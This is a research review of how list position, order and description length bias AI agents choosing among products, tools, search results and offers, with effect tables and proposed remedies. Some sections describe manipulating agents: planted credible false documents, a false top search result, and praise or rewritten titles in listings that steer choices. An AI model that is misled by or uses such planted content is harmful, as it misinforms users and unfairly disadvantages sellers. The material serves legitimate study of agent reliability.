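An agent that buys a product or calls a software tool often has to pick from a list in which several items would do. Experiments with both kinds of choice have found that an item's place in the list affects which one the agent picks, and can almost entirely determine the choice when the items are identical. The evidence on the length of descriptions is much more limited. The experiments test only the choice itself, while real agents may also search in several steps before they choose.

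### Eight products in a shuffled grid

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. An agent receives a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. Its instructions give no particular requirements and ask it to choose what would suit a typical person. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 scenarios, each with the products in a random order. They also randomly varied every product's price, rating and number of reviews, and randomly assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

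They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which estimates the effect of every feature at once. It gives product j a value

V_j = β_row + β_column + β_tags + β_price ln(price) + β_rating × rating + β_reviews ln(reviews) + θ_j,

where β_row applies only in the top row, and θ_j is the appeal of the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k),

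where the sum runs over all eight products. Adding β to a product's value therefore multiplies its odds, the chance that the agent picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't, by e^β.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-row coefficient | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| New chance for a product with 10% in the bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
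| Price rise that cancels the advantage | 113% | 91% | 17% |

The last row of the table divides the top-row coefficient by the price coefficient. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row has about the same effect as halving its price. This is partly an extrapolation, because the experiment seldom changed prices that much.

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The next table uses the coefficients to estimate the percentage of choices each slot would get if all eight products were identical. An even split would give each slot 12.5%.

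| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

The top left corner is by far the best place for a seller whose customers use GPT-4.1, but it is worse than average if they use Claude Sonnet 4. These shares are based on the assumption that row and column effects add up, so they would not reflect an extra preference for one particular corner.

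### The same products as a plain list

The bias persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot of the web page with a list of product data in JSON, a text format for software, so the page's layout does not explain it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times as high in the first of the eight places as in the last. If the products were identical, the model would choose the first about 31% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first place most, with an odds ratio of 2.9, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third, with a ratio of 2.0.

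Claude favoured first place in the list, but in the grid it tended to pass over the top left corner. We therefore can't infer from a result in one layout which slot a model will favour in another.

A preference can also change when a company updates its model. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The top-row coefficient rose from −0.071 to 0.586, which raised the odds ratio from 0.93 to 1.8. Allouah and colleagues describe this as a reversal, although the preview version was close to neutral between the rows. The official release's coefficient also rose, from 0.344 to 0.659, when the researchers repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, less than two months after the first run. The other two models hardly changed.

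### What first place is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how strongly models prefer the first item, since how often an agent picks it doesn't show this. They showed models two matched products, such as two pairs of headphones, and asked which one to recommend. They counterbalanced the order and added a sales message to one description. GPT-4o recommended the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where the message had little influence. The overall figure depends on the mix of messages, because a strong message decides the choice regardless of the product's position.

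When the products were identical and cost the same, every model picked the first one almost every time. The researchers then raised the price of the first product until the model picked it only half the time.

| | Price rise that cancels first place |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | over 80% |
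| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% |

For GPT-4o, first place is little more than a tie-breaker, worth about $1.30 on headphones that cost $130. The last two models barely react to price, so their figures could reflect either a strong preference for first place or a disregard for price.

A value of about 1% is far below the 91% and 113% from ACES. The models and layouts differ, but another test in ACES suggests a better explanation: a slot's value in money depends on the assortment as well as the model, so it can't be carried over from one assortment to another. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the cheaper one only 0.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9.3% of the time, although these models had valued the top row as highly as a halved price in a varied assortment. Even a small discount gives the agent a reason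 to choose when nothing else differs, but it matters little among products that also differ in brand, rating and reviews, where position can have more influence.

### Tools that do the same job

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied tools instead of products in *BIASBUSTERS*. They sorted 50 real online services into ten groups of five. The services in each group did the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation, and the researchers prepared 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Each model answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

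Their ideal is an even spread of 20% per tool and 20% per position. Much as Tang and colleagues did for answer letters, they measure how many choices would have to move to reach it:

δ_tool = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K| and δ_pos = ½ Σ |Qₖ − 1/K|,

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i, Qₖ the share that went to position k, and K the number of tools. An agent that always picks the first tool has a δ_pos of 0.8 and a δ_tool of 0, because the rotation puts each tool first equally often. An agent that always picks the same tool has the opposite scores.

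| | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Blankenstein and colleagues found that in some groups of tools, a model kept choosing the same tool wherever it was listed. In others, no tool stood out and the model favoured early positions in the list. This trade-off partly results from how the preferences are measured, because a model that follows one tool as the order rotates spreads its choices evenly over the positions. A low position score can therefore hide a position preference that would appear if the favourite tool were removed. The researchers also average the position and tool scores, which gives 0.4 both for an agent that always picks the first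 tool and for one that always picks the same tool. The seven models averaged 0.25 to 0.38 on this combined score.

A model may have a good reason to prefer one tool. Gemini and Qwen3-235B more often chose tools whose descriptions better matched the requests, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.41. But exposure alone can also create a preference. Further training on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool raised that tool's share of Qwen3-8B's choices from 0.6% to 12.8%. The exam studies did not directly test whether training data creates a preference for certain answer letters.

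### When the listings give the agent a reason

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, used pairs of invented tools so that the amount of information the listings gave could be varied. When the listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, both run at temperature 0, picked a tool about 86% of the time when it came first and about 14% when it came second.

GPT-5.4-nano favoured the first tool listed by 47 points when the two listings described equivalent tools in different words. When only one tool covered the country or language in the request, the model always picked it, so the gap was zero. The model favoured the second tool listed, by 71 points, when one tool had a numerical limit too small for the task, such as three recipients for an email to 120 people, and that tool's listing also contained praise. Yin and colleagues found a similar reversal with résumés and colours, where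 the preferred position depended on the quality of the options.

An earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang included other companies' models. Given two tools with neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models favoured the first, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time.

### The letter A and the top of the page

An agent that works from screenshots often chooses by naming a label drawn on the image, so the same question arises as in multiple-choice tests of whether a model favours a label or a place. To separate the two in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) made pictures of shelves with 12 products marked A to L. They moved each product through every place on the shelf and put the letters in normal, reverse or random order. Their model of the choices is again a conditional logit, with one term each for the letter, the place and the product.

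| | Odds ratio, letter A against an average letter | Odds ratio, top shelf against bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8 | 2.0 |

All three models show both preferences, though the estimate of GPT-6 Luna's preference for the top shelf is very uncertain. People who choose from photographs of shelves also favour the top, but only by a factor of about 1.1. When the researchers used the letters M to X, M gained far less than A had, so the models don't simply favour the first label in a set.

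The preference for the top shelf depended more on order than on height. When the picture was upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When each shelf came as a separate image, they favoured the one they received first. An agent that picks by letter from a screenshot can therefore prefer both a certain label and a certain position, and the two preferences add up when the top-left product is also labelled A.

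### Do longer descriptions win?

A longer description usually contains more facts, more praise or more of the words in the user's request, and any of these can attract an agent. None of these studies varied length alone, but each puts a limit on how large the effect of length could be.

Blankenstein and colleagues compared the length of each tool's name and description with how often models chose it. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.10 in three models, and none was statistically significant. With only 50 tools, a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so a moderate preference for long descriptions could have gone unnoticed.

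Wang used neutral filler, such as "This entry is listed by the directory", to make the praised and plain listings equally long. Four phrases of praise still raised a tool's share by 44 points in GPT-5.4-nano and 43 in GPT-5.4-mini, while a verifiable specification raised it by 28 and 40 points, respectively. Praise and information evidently increase a tool's share without extra length, but this design can't measure the effect of length alone.

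Buecheler and colleagues came closest to testing length when they added a useless sentence, "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing," to one product's description. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked that product 99% of the time, but a price rise of 2% cancelled the advantage. A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product offset a price rise of 12.9%. The figure was still 10.6% when the other product had a neutral sentence of similar length, so most of the claim's effect came from its meaning.

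The other chat models picked the product with the useless sentence 42% to 53% of the time. A figure near 50% could mean that a model ignored the sentence or that it always took the first product. Even this test doesn't fully isolate length, because the serial number adds information as well as words. The test also adds only one short sentence, so it doesn't measure the effect of doubling a description's length.

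GPT-4o showed little preference for or against padding when it acted as a judge in Soumik's test, where it could declare a tie. Here it had to recommend one of two nearly identical products, so even a very weak preference could decide the choice every time.

In another part of the ACES study, GPT-4.1 rewrote product titles to appeal to shopping agents. It cut a mouse pad's title from about 30 words to 20, and the product's share among GPT-4.1 shoppers rose by 21.8 points. The new title also included "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front, so the gain may have nothing to do with length. Across all products, the rewrites raised the average share by 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the shopper, and three quarters of the individual changes were not significant.

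### Choices without a correct answer

When an agent chooses among five equivalent weather services, no choice is more correct than another, so researchers can't measure accuracy, and high accuracy can't hide a bias. To separate bias from preference, they have to use identical items or estimate the model's preferences separately, as the logit models do.

This may explain why a small position effect in exams doesn't guarantee a small one in tool choice. When models answered English exam questions step by step, Li and colleagues measured similar position effects for DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (2.7 points). Blankenstein and colleagues also had models reason briefly before each choice, but among interchangeable tools, DeepSeek's experimental version of V3.2 had three times the position bias of Qwen3-235B. Their scores of 0.504 and 0.168 were the highest and lowest of the seven models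 tested, although the two studies measured position effects on different scales.

A model's position bias may run in the same direction in exams and tool choice when both give it little to go on. When Ovcharov hid the exam questions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model seldom chose the first option and did best when the correct option came last. It also favoured the second of two neutral tool listings. These results are consistent with a general preference for later options, but they come from a single model in two unusual tests.

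Position bias matters little when a request has something close to a correct answer, as when a user asks an agent for a pink stapler rather than a good one. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose that product, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the three larger models picked the one product that met a stated need on 90% to 96% of shelves, regardless of its place or letter.

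When there is no correct answer, it is also less clear who loses. A shopper loses nothing if an agent takes the first of several equally good products, but the sellers further down lose the sale. The shopper does lose if the products differ slightly in quality and the agent overlooks this. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose another product 28.7% of the time. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with position, since the reasons in the models' output were sometimes that the chosen product had the most common rating or that the difference was too small to matter.

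As with search results, favouring the top row can be reasonable if a shop puts its most relevant products there. But this can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 passed over the top left corner or why Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second of two identical tools.

### Remedies

Telling an agent to ignore position had little effect. Allouah and colleagues added an instruction to judge products only by their description, price, ratings, reviews and tags. In a third version, they also told the agent that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows the odds ratio for the top row.

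| | Usual prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The researchers report a significant reduction only for Gemini, but Claude's decline is more than three times its standard error, so the instruction probably helped Claude a little too. Telling the models what the user wanted helped more. When the prompt described a price-sensitive user, a place in the top row offset a price rise of only 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, compared with about 100% under the usual prompt. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in models that grade texts.

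Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that could handle a request, then picked one of them at random instead of letting the agent choose. This reduced position bias from 0.422 to 0.079 and tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two were suitable. Picking at random also prevents the agent from choosing one suitable tool over another for a good reason, such as speed or reliability.

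Clearer listings can help an agent find such reasons. Wang replaced prose descriptions with separate fields for each tool's capabilities and limits, and left out the praise. On tasks where one tool's numerical limit was too small, GPT-5.4-nano's share of correct choices rose from 49% to 88%, and its preference for the second slot shrank from 71 points to 20. GPT-5.4-mini had a smaller preference of 14 points, which disappeared. Warning the agents that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models.

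Kim and colleagues corrected the choices afterwards. They used some product categories to estimate the effects of letters and places, then subtracted those effects from the results for other categories. For Qwen3.8-Flash on photographs of real shelves, this cut the share of choices that went to the first letter from 37.3% to 10.0%, close to the 9.0% that an even split would give. The correction is better suited to market research, where someone analyses many choices, than to a single purchase. It would also require new estimates whenever the model or the type of image changed.

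Wang recommends that the directories where agents find tools shuffle their lists for each request. This would not change an agent's bias, but it would spread the benefit evenly among the tools. GPT-5.4-nano would still pick the first of two identical tools 86% of the time, but each tool would come first in half of the requests and so receive half of the calls. Wang did not test this in a working directory. Shuffling would also remove any useful information in the original order, so it suits interchangeable tools better than search results ranked by relevance.

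## Do order effects grow or fade over many steps?

The effect of order may fade during a task, because an agent that opens the wrong page or picks the wrong tool can often go back and try another. It may also grow, because an early choice can shape what the agent looks for next. The result depends on how often order causes an error at each step and how often the agent later repairs it.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

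Suppose a task has ten steps and a single unrepaired error ruins it. If each step has an independent chance e of such an error, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − e)^10. With an error rate of 5%, that is 60%. If position bias raises the error rate by five points, to 10%, the probability of success falls by 25 points, to 35%.

Backtracking shrinks this gap. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, it succeeds with probability

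(1 − e(1 − r))^10.

| Share of errors repaired | Success with 5% errors per step | Success with 10% errors per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| 50% | 78% | 60% | 18 |
| 80% | 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 95% | 98% | 95% | 2 |

In the table, agents repair errors caused by order as readily as any others. Real agents may not, for instance if they check a choice by rereading the same list in the same order. Suppose an agent repairs 80% of its ordinary errors, which occur at 5% of steps, but only 20% of the errors that position bias adds at another 5%. Its success rate is then 90% without the bias and 60% with it. This 30-point gap is wider than the gap for an agent that never backtracks.

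Position bias doesn't always add errors. In a randomly ordered list, a preference for the first item helps when that item happens to be the best and hurts otherwise.

### One swap on the first page of results

The first section described how Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on an agent's first page of search results. They invented worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents each, so that models could not answer from memory. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents correctly name Ines Ashdown, two wrongly name Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The agent's first search returns one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. The swap changed only the order of the two that name a candidate.

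They ran 200 worlds in both orders on ten models. For comparison, they gave the models all five relevant documents in full, with no searching. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of wrong answers rose when a document for the wrong candidate came first. The last column shows how often the models declined to choose a candidate after searching.

| | Rise during search | Rise with all evidence at once | No choice after searching |
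|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |

During search, Xiao and Yu detected an effect in nine of the ten models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 points. Fable 5 is listed with them, but so many of its responses were missing that the true effect could run in either direction. When the models received all the evidence at once, Xiao and Yu detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next.

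The two tests differ in other ways, so this contrast doesn't show that searching itself makes models more sensitive to order. The agents had only three tool calls, and each search or opened document used one. After a single search, an agent could open one document for each candidate and find them tied, while a model given all the evidence saw three documents for one candidate and two for the other. Position matters most when candidates are close, so the tie could explain part of the larger effect. The search results also included nine-word extracts that often named a candidate, which let an agent answer without opening any documents. In the test without searching, the researchers shuffled the remaining documents separately for each condition, so the conditions differed in more than which document came first.

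Refusals make effect sizes hard to compare between models. GLM-5 has one of the smallest effects in the table, but it declined to choose in 89% of trials. When the wrong candidate's document came first, it chose in about 17 of 198 trials, and nearly all of those choices were wrong. It chose in about 27 trials when the right candidate's document came first, and was almost never wrong. So when GLM-5 did choose, it seems to have followed the first document most of the time.

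An earlier version of the experiment offers a hint about how more steps would change the order effect. In that version, Xiao and Yu checked the three-call limit only once per turn, so an agent could exceed it by making several calls at once. Order changed Opus 5's share of wrong answers by 7 percentage points. When Xiao and Yu began to check every call, the effect rose to 36 points. But it barely changed in Haiku 4.5 (31 and 32 points) or MiniMax (45 and 44), and in GLM-5 it fell from 28 to 20. Extra calls may reduce the order effect only in models that use them to open the other document.

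### Documents left unopened and documents ignored

The table divides each model's wrong answers by whether the model had opened a document supporting the right answer. It covers about 200 trials per model, all with the wrong candidate's document first. The counts are approximate because Xiao and Yu report rounded shares. Some of these errors would have occurred whichever document came first.

| | Wrong without opening a correct document | Wrong after opening one |
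|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 133 |
| Qwen3-Next | 41 | 35 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 19 | 119 |

Opus 5 opened a correct document in only 58 trials and made no errors in them, so an instruction to open a source for each candidate might remove most of its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a correct document in 193 trials but gave the wrong answer in about 133, so reading more would not be enough. Xiao and Yu classify five models, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, as failing mainly when they don't open a correct document, because their error rate was much higher in those trials. But Sonnet 4.6 rarely failed to open one, and three quarters of its wrong answers came after it had done so.

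Selvam and Ghosh swapped pages in frozen search records, so the agent could not respond by opening other pages or searching again. In the main experiment, swaps across the full list of five results raised the higher-placed page's citation rate by 30 points, but there were only ten such swaps. In a separate check with nine, the effect was close to zero. Xiao and Yu may have found larger effects partly because their agent could choose what to read, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

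### When an early lean steers the search

An order effect can grow if the first result gives the agent a guess and the agent then searches for evidence for it. Xiao and Yu tested the second half of this process by having the user suggest a wrong answer before the search began. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched keywords, so these queries mostly returned documents that supported the suggestion. The share of trials in which Luna saw any evidence against the suggestion fell from 76% to 21%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy in Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6. The guess came from a user, however, and a model may trust a user more than the top search result.

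An agent's earlier steps can also keep it on the wrong path. In another test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that led to a dead end. They counted an agent as switching to the productive route if any later search returned mostly documents from that route. Qwen3-Next switched in every trial without a record, in 87% of trials with an equally long record of neutral work, and in 23.5% with the dead-end record. Compared with the neutral record, the dead-end record reduced switching by 4 to 17 percentage points in seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax. The record's length alone therefore explains little of the effect.

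These agents inherited work that the researchers had written. In an exploratory version, the agents did the work themselves, with a limit of 12 calls and their first five searches rigged to favour the dead end. Opus 5 almost always kept searching beyond the rigged results and found the productive route in 85% of trials. Qwen3-Next's main problem was that it stopped too early to recover. It reached an unrigged search in only 12.5% of trials, but switched in 96% of those.

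Asking agents to look for evidence against their leading answer helped some of them. After a wrong suggestion from the user, this instruction raised accuracy by 40 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 points in GLM-5. It lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents. How many of its errors an agent corrects therefore depends on both whether it looks for opposing evidence and how it weighs what it finds.

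*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes a statistical correction for biased search. In a simulation, a search process chose from 30 documents in up to four rounds, and what it found affected its later queries and whether it continued. Reversing the ranking of the same documents shifted the average of the evidence it opened by 0.75. Reweighting the evidence based on the probability of each selection and each decision to continue reduced the difference to 0.001. This worked because the researchers knew those probabilities and gave every document some chance of selection. Reweighting can't recover a document that an agent would never open, and for a language model, researchers would have to estimate the probabilities.

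### Longer research tasks

Deep research agents plan an investigation, search many times and write a long report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents adopt a false conclusion from invented but credible-looking documents. The study gave 100 tasks to two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models.

The rank of the false documents hardly mattered. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the false documents were at the front of the search results, 65.5% when they were spread through the results and 64.5% when they were at the back. For each combination of system and model, the rate varied by no more than six points across these placements. The agents received ten results per search, so they still received the documents at the back.

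The stage at which the false material entered the task mattered much more. The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| | Before the research | During the research | Just before the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | 53.3% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| WebThinker | 27.7% | 38.7% | 87.7% |

False material influenced the report less when it arrived early, as we would expect if agents correct some of their errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research can challenge or displace misleading evidence. WebThinker compresses what it reads and drafts its report section by section, which may explain why early material influenced it less. But late material sits closest to the report in the agent's input, and models sometimes give more weight to recent text. To separate error correction from a preference for recent text, researchers could insert the false material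 late and then let the agent continue its research before writing.

Checking the finished report corrected some of the errors. Without any defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. When a second agent checked the report claim by claim, the range was 20% to 58%. That agent searched the same mixture of true and false documents, so it could find the misleading material again and accept it.

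A false article at the top of the results can also mislead an agent for the rest of its task. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave agents an invented web of thousands of pages and placed one plausible false article first in the results of their first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agents had access to accurate articles and up to 100 rounds of tool calls in which to recover, but they rarely searched more when sources conflicted.

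The agents may have anchored on the top result. The main comparison can't test this, because it is between searches with the false article in first place and searches without it, which differ in both content and order. The article might have misled the agents from fifth place too. The results from Zhu and colleagues make that plausible, though they studied other systems and other kinds of documents.

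None of these experiments involved software work, where recovery might be easier. If an agent picks the wrong library or edits the wrong file because it came first in a list, a failing test may reveal the mistake. But a poor design that passes the tests would go unnoticed. The experiments also don't provide the numbers needed for the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues measured the final report and Xiao and Yu the final answer, but neither reported an error rate for each step or the share of errors that agents repaired. A study of software agents would need to measure both and separate errors caused by order from other errors.

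### The first offer to arrive

Candidates can also arrive one after another in a task with several steps. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which one agent acts for a customer and others act for restaurants or building contractors. The customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives offers and pays for one.

When search results listed three identical businesses, the stronger models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

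The order in which offers arrived had a much stronger effect. Every model favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Such a strong preference for first place is less common when models make a single choice from a list. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), only five of the 28 models that booked hotels showed it, picking the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever the hotels offered.

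The researchers think that the market agents took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing all of them. If so, the effect occurs because the agents stop early, much as Qwen3-Next stopped before it could leave the dead end. Showing the agents all the offers together might remove most of the effect, or leave only the smaller preference for certain positions in a list.

Taking the first offer can leave customers worse off if a better one comes later. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that came early. Longer lists also gave the agents more text to process, so the preference for early offers may explain only part of the loss.

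### When one agent's choice changes the next agent's list

Order effects could also grow across a group of agents if popular items move up the list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The next agent saw the updated recommendation counts. The titles were in random order in some groups and had the most recommended first in others. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight groups of 720 agents in each condition.

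Seeing the counts changed what every model recommended, even when the order was random. Sorting the list by popularity moved 12 of the 13 models further from the choices they made without counts. The prompt for the sorted list also stated that popular songs came first, so position alone might not explain the extra change.

A strong position bias is unlikely to be the main cause. When the agents saw no counts, most models chose about equally from all 48 list positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early ones. People in the original experiment favoured the top of the list much more strongly. Yet in 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to what people preferred without seeing the counts, while the model groups showed no reliable correction. The comparison is rough because the human and model experiments used different songs, and the models read lyrics instead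 of listening to music.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest that even a small position bias could lead a group to favour whichever option was listed first early on. They did not test this, but it could happen if the more popular option is always listed first. Suppose agents choose between two equally good tools, and being listed first adds five percentage points to a tool's chance of selection. Whichever tool gets ahead by chance then receives 55% of later choices and tends to stay ahead.

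If one tool is better and this adds two points to its chance of being chosen, a worse tool that gets ahead can still keep its lead, because it receives 50 − 2 + 5 = 53% of later choices. If the advantage is eight points, the worse tool receives only 47% and eventually loses first place. A small position bias can therefore preserve an early mistake only when the tools are close in quality. Even then, the leading tool's share stays near 53% unless agents also respond to its popularity, as they did with the songs.

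Hashemi and colleagues propose separating the effect of position from the effect of popularity by listing the least popular songs first. A preference for early places would then favour unpopular songs, while a response to popularity would favour the songs at the bottom.

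## What experiment would show whether the biases carry over?

Most of the evidence so far compares formats using different questions, so differences in a model's results could come from the questions or the format. A better study would use the same questions in every format.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison for gender bias. They gave three small models the same questions with fixed options, with agreement scales and with no options. They asked each version ten times and had a fourth model sort the open answers into the original categories. The format changed the measured bias and reversed some rankings, partly because models could decline to answer in free text. But they varied the order of the options only to average out position effects, and did not compare those effects between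 formats.

*AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in language models, comes closer. It reversed the response options in both the closed and open-ended versions of its questions. The reversal raised the average score by 0.03 in the closed version and lowered it by 0.03 in the open one. But the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 in the closed version and only 0.73 in the open one. Order may have affected individual models more in the open version, or the open answers may have been noisier. Repeating identical prompts would show which explanation is right.

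### One item in four formats

Suppose one item is the question "Which place hosted the first Winter Olympics?" (Real items would have to be harder.) The correct candidate is Chamonix, and the wrong ones are St. Moritz, Lake Placid and Innsbruck. Each candidate has a short description with no mention of the Olympics.

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Lettered options | The question and four lines marked A to D, such as "A. Chamonix, a ski resort in the French Alps" |
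| Prose | The question and one sentence that lists the same names and descriptions without letters |
| Search results | The question and a search tool that returns four results, with the names as titles and the descriptions as extracts |
| Open question | The question alone, with a request to list four possible answers, describe each briefly and then choose one |

Researchers would first ask the models the open question many times and use their most common wrong answers as the wrong candidates. The candidates in the first three formats would then resemble those that a model comes up with on its own.

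When a model answers an open question by first listing four possible answers, it probably puts its favourite first, so the original order can't separate the effect of position from the effect of preference. Researchers can stop the model after it writes the list, reorder the four answers, and let it continue. If the list lacks the correct answer, researchers can still test whether the model favours a position, but not whether position affects accuracy. The model should also answer each question once without a list, in case listing changes its answer.

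Every format should allow the same replies, including "I can't tell." If a model may give that reply after a search but must choose a letter in an exam, its biases will seem to differ between the two. The researchers should also report how often each model uses the reply. The grader, whether human or model, should not know the order in which the candidates were shown.

### Varying position, length and reasoning

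The simple rotation in the first section puts each candidate in each position once, but it keeps the same neighbours together, so Berlin comes directly after Paris in three of the four orders. An option's neighbours can affect how often a model chooses it. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) varied the position of the wrong option that was closest in meaning to the correct one. Claude 3 Haiku chose that wrong option 43.6% of the time when it was next to the correct option and 33.4% of the time when it was further away. The orders below avoid this problem because each candidate comes directly after each of the others exactly once.

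| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Chamonix | St. Moritz | Innsbruck | Lake Placid |
| Order 2 | St. Moritz | Lake Placid | Chamonix | Innsbruck |
| Order 3 | Lake Placid | Innsbruck | St. Moritz | Chamonix |
| Order 4 | Innsbruck | Chamonix | Lake Placid | St. Moritz |

The test for length bias needs a short and a long version of each description, with the same facts in both. For example, "A ski resort in the French Alps" has seven words, while "A place in the part of the Alps that belongs to France, where people go in order to ski" has 19. It is sensible to make the long version more than twice as long as the short one, because *OffsetBias* (2024) found that length began to sway a model judge when the worse response was more than twice as long as the better one. The study would have three length conditions: all candidates short, only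 the correct one long, and only one wrong candidate long.

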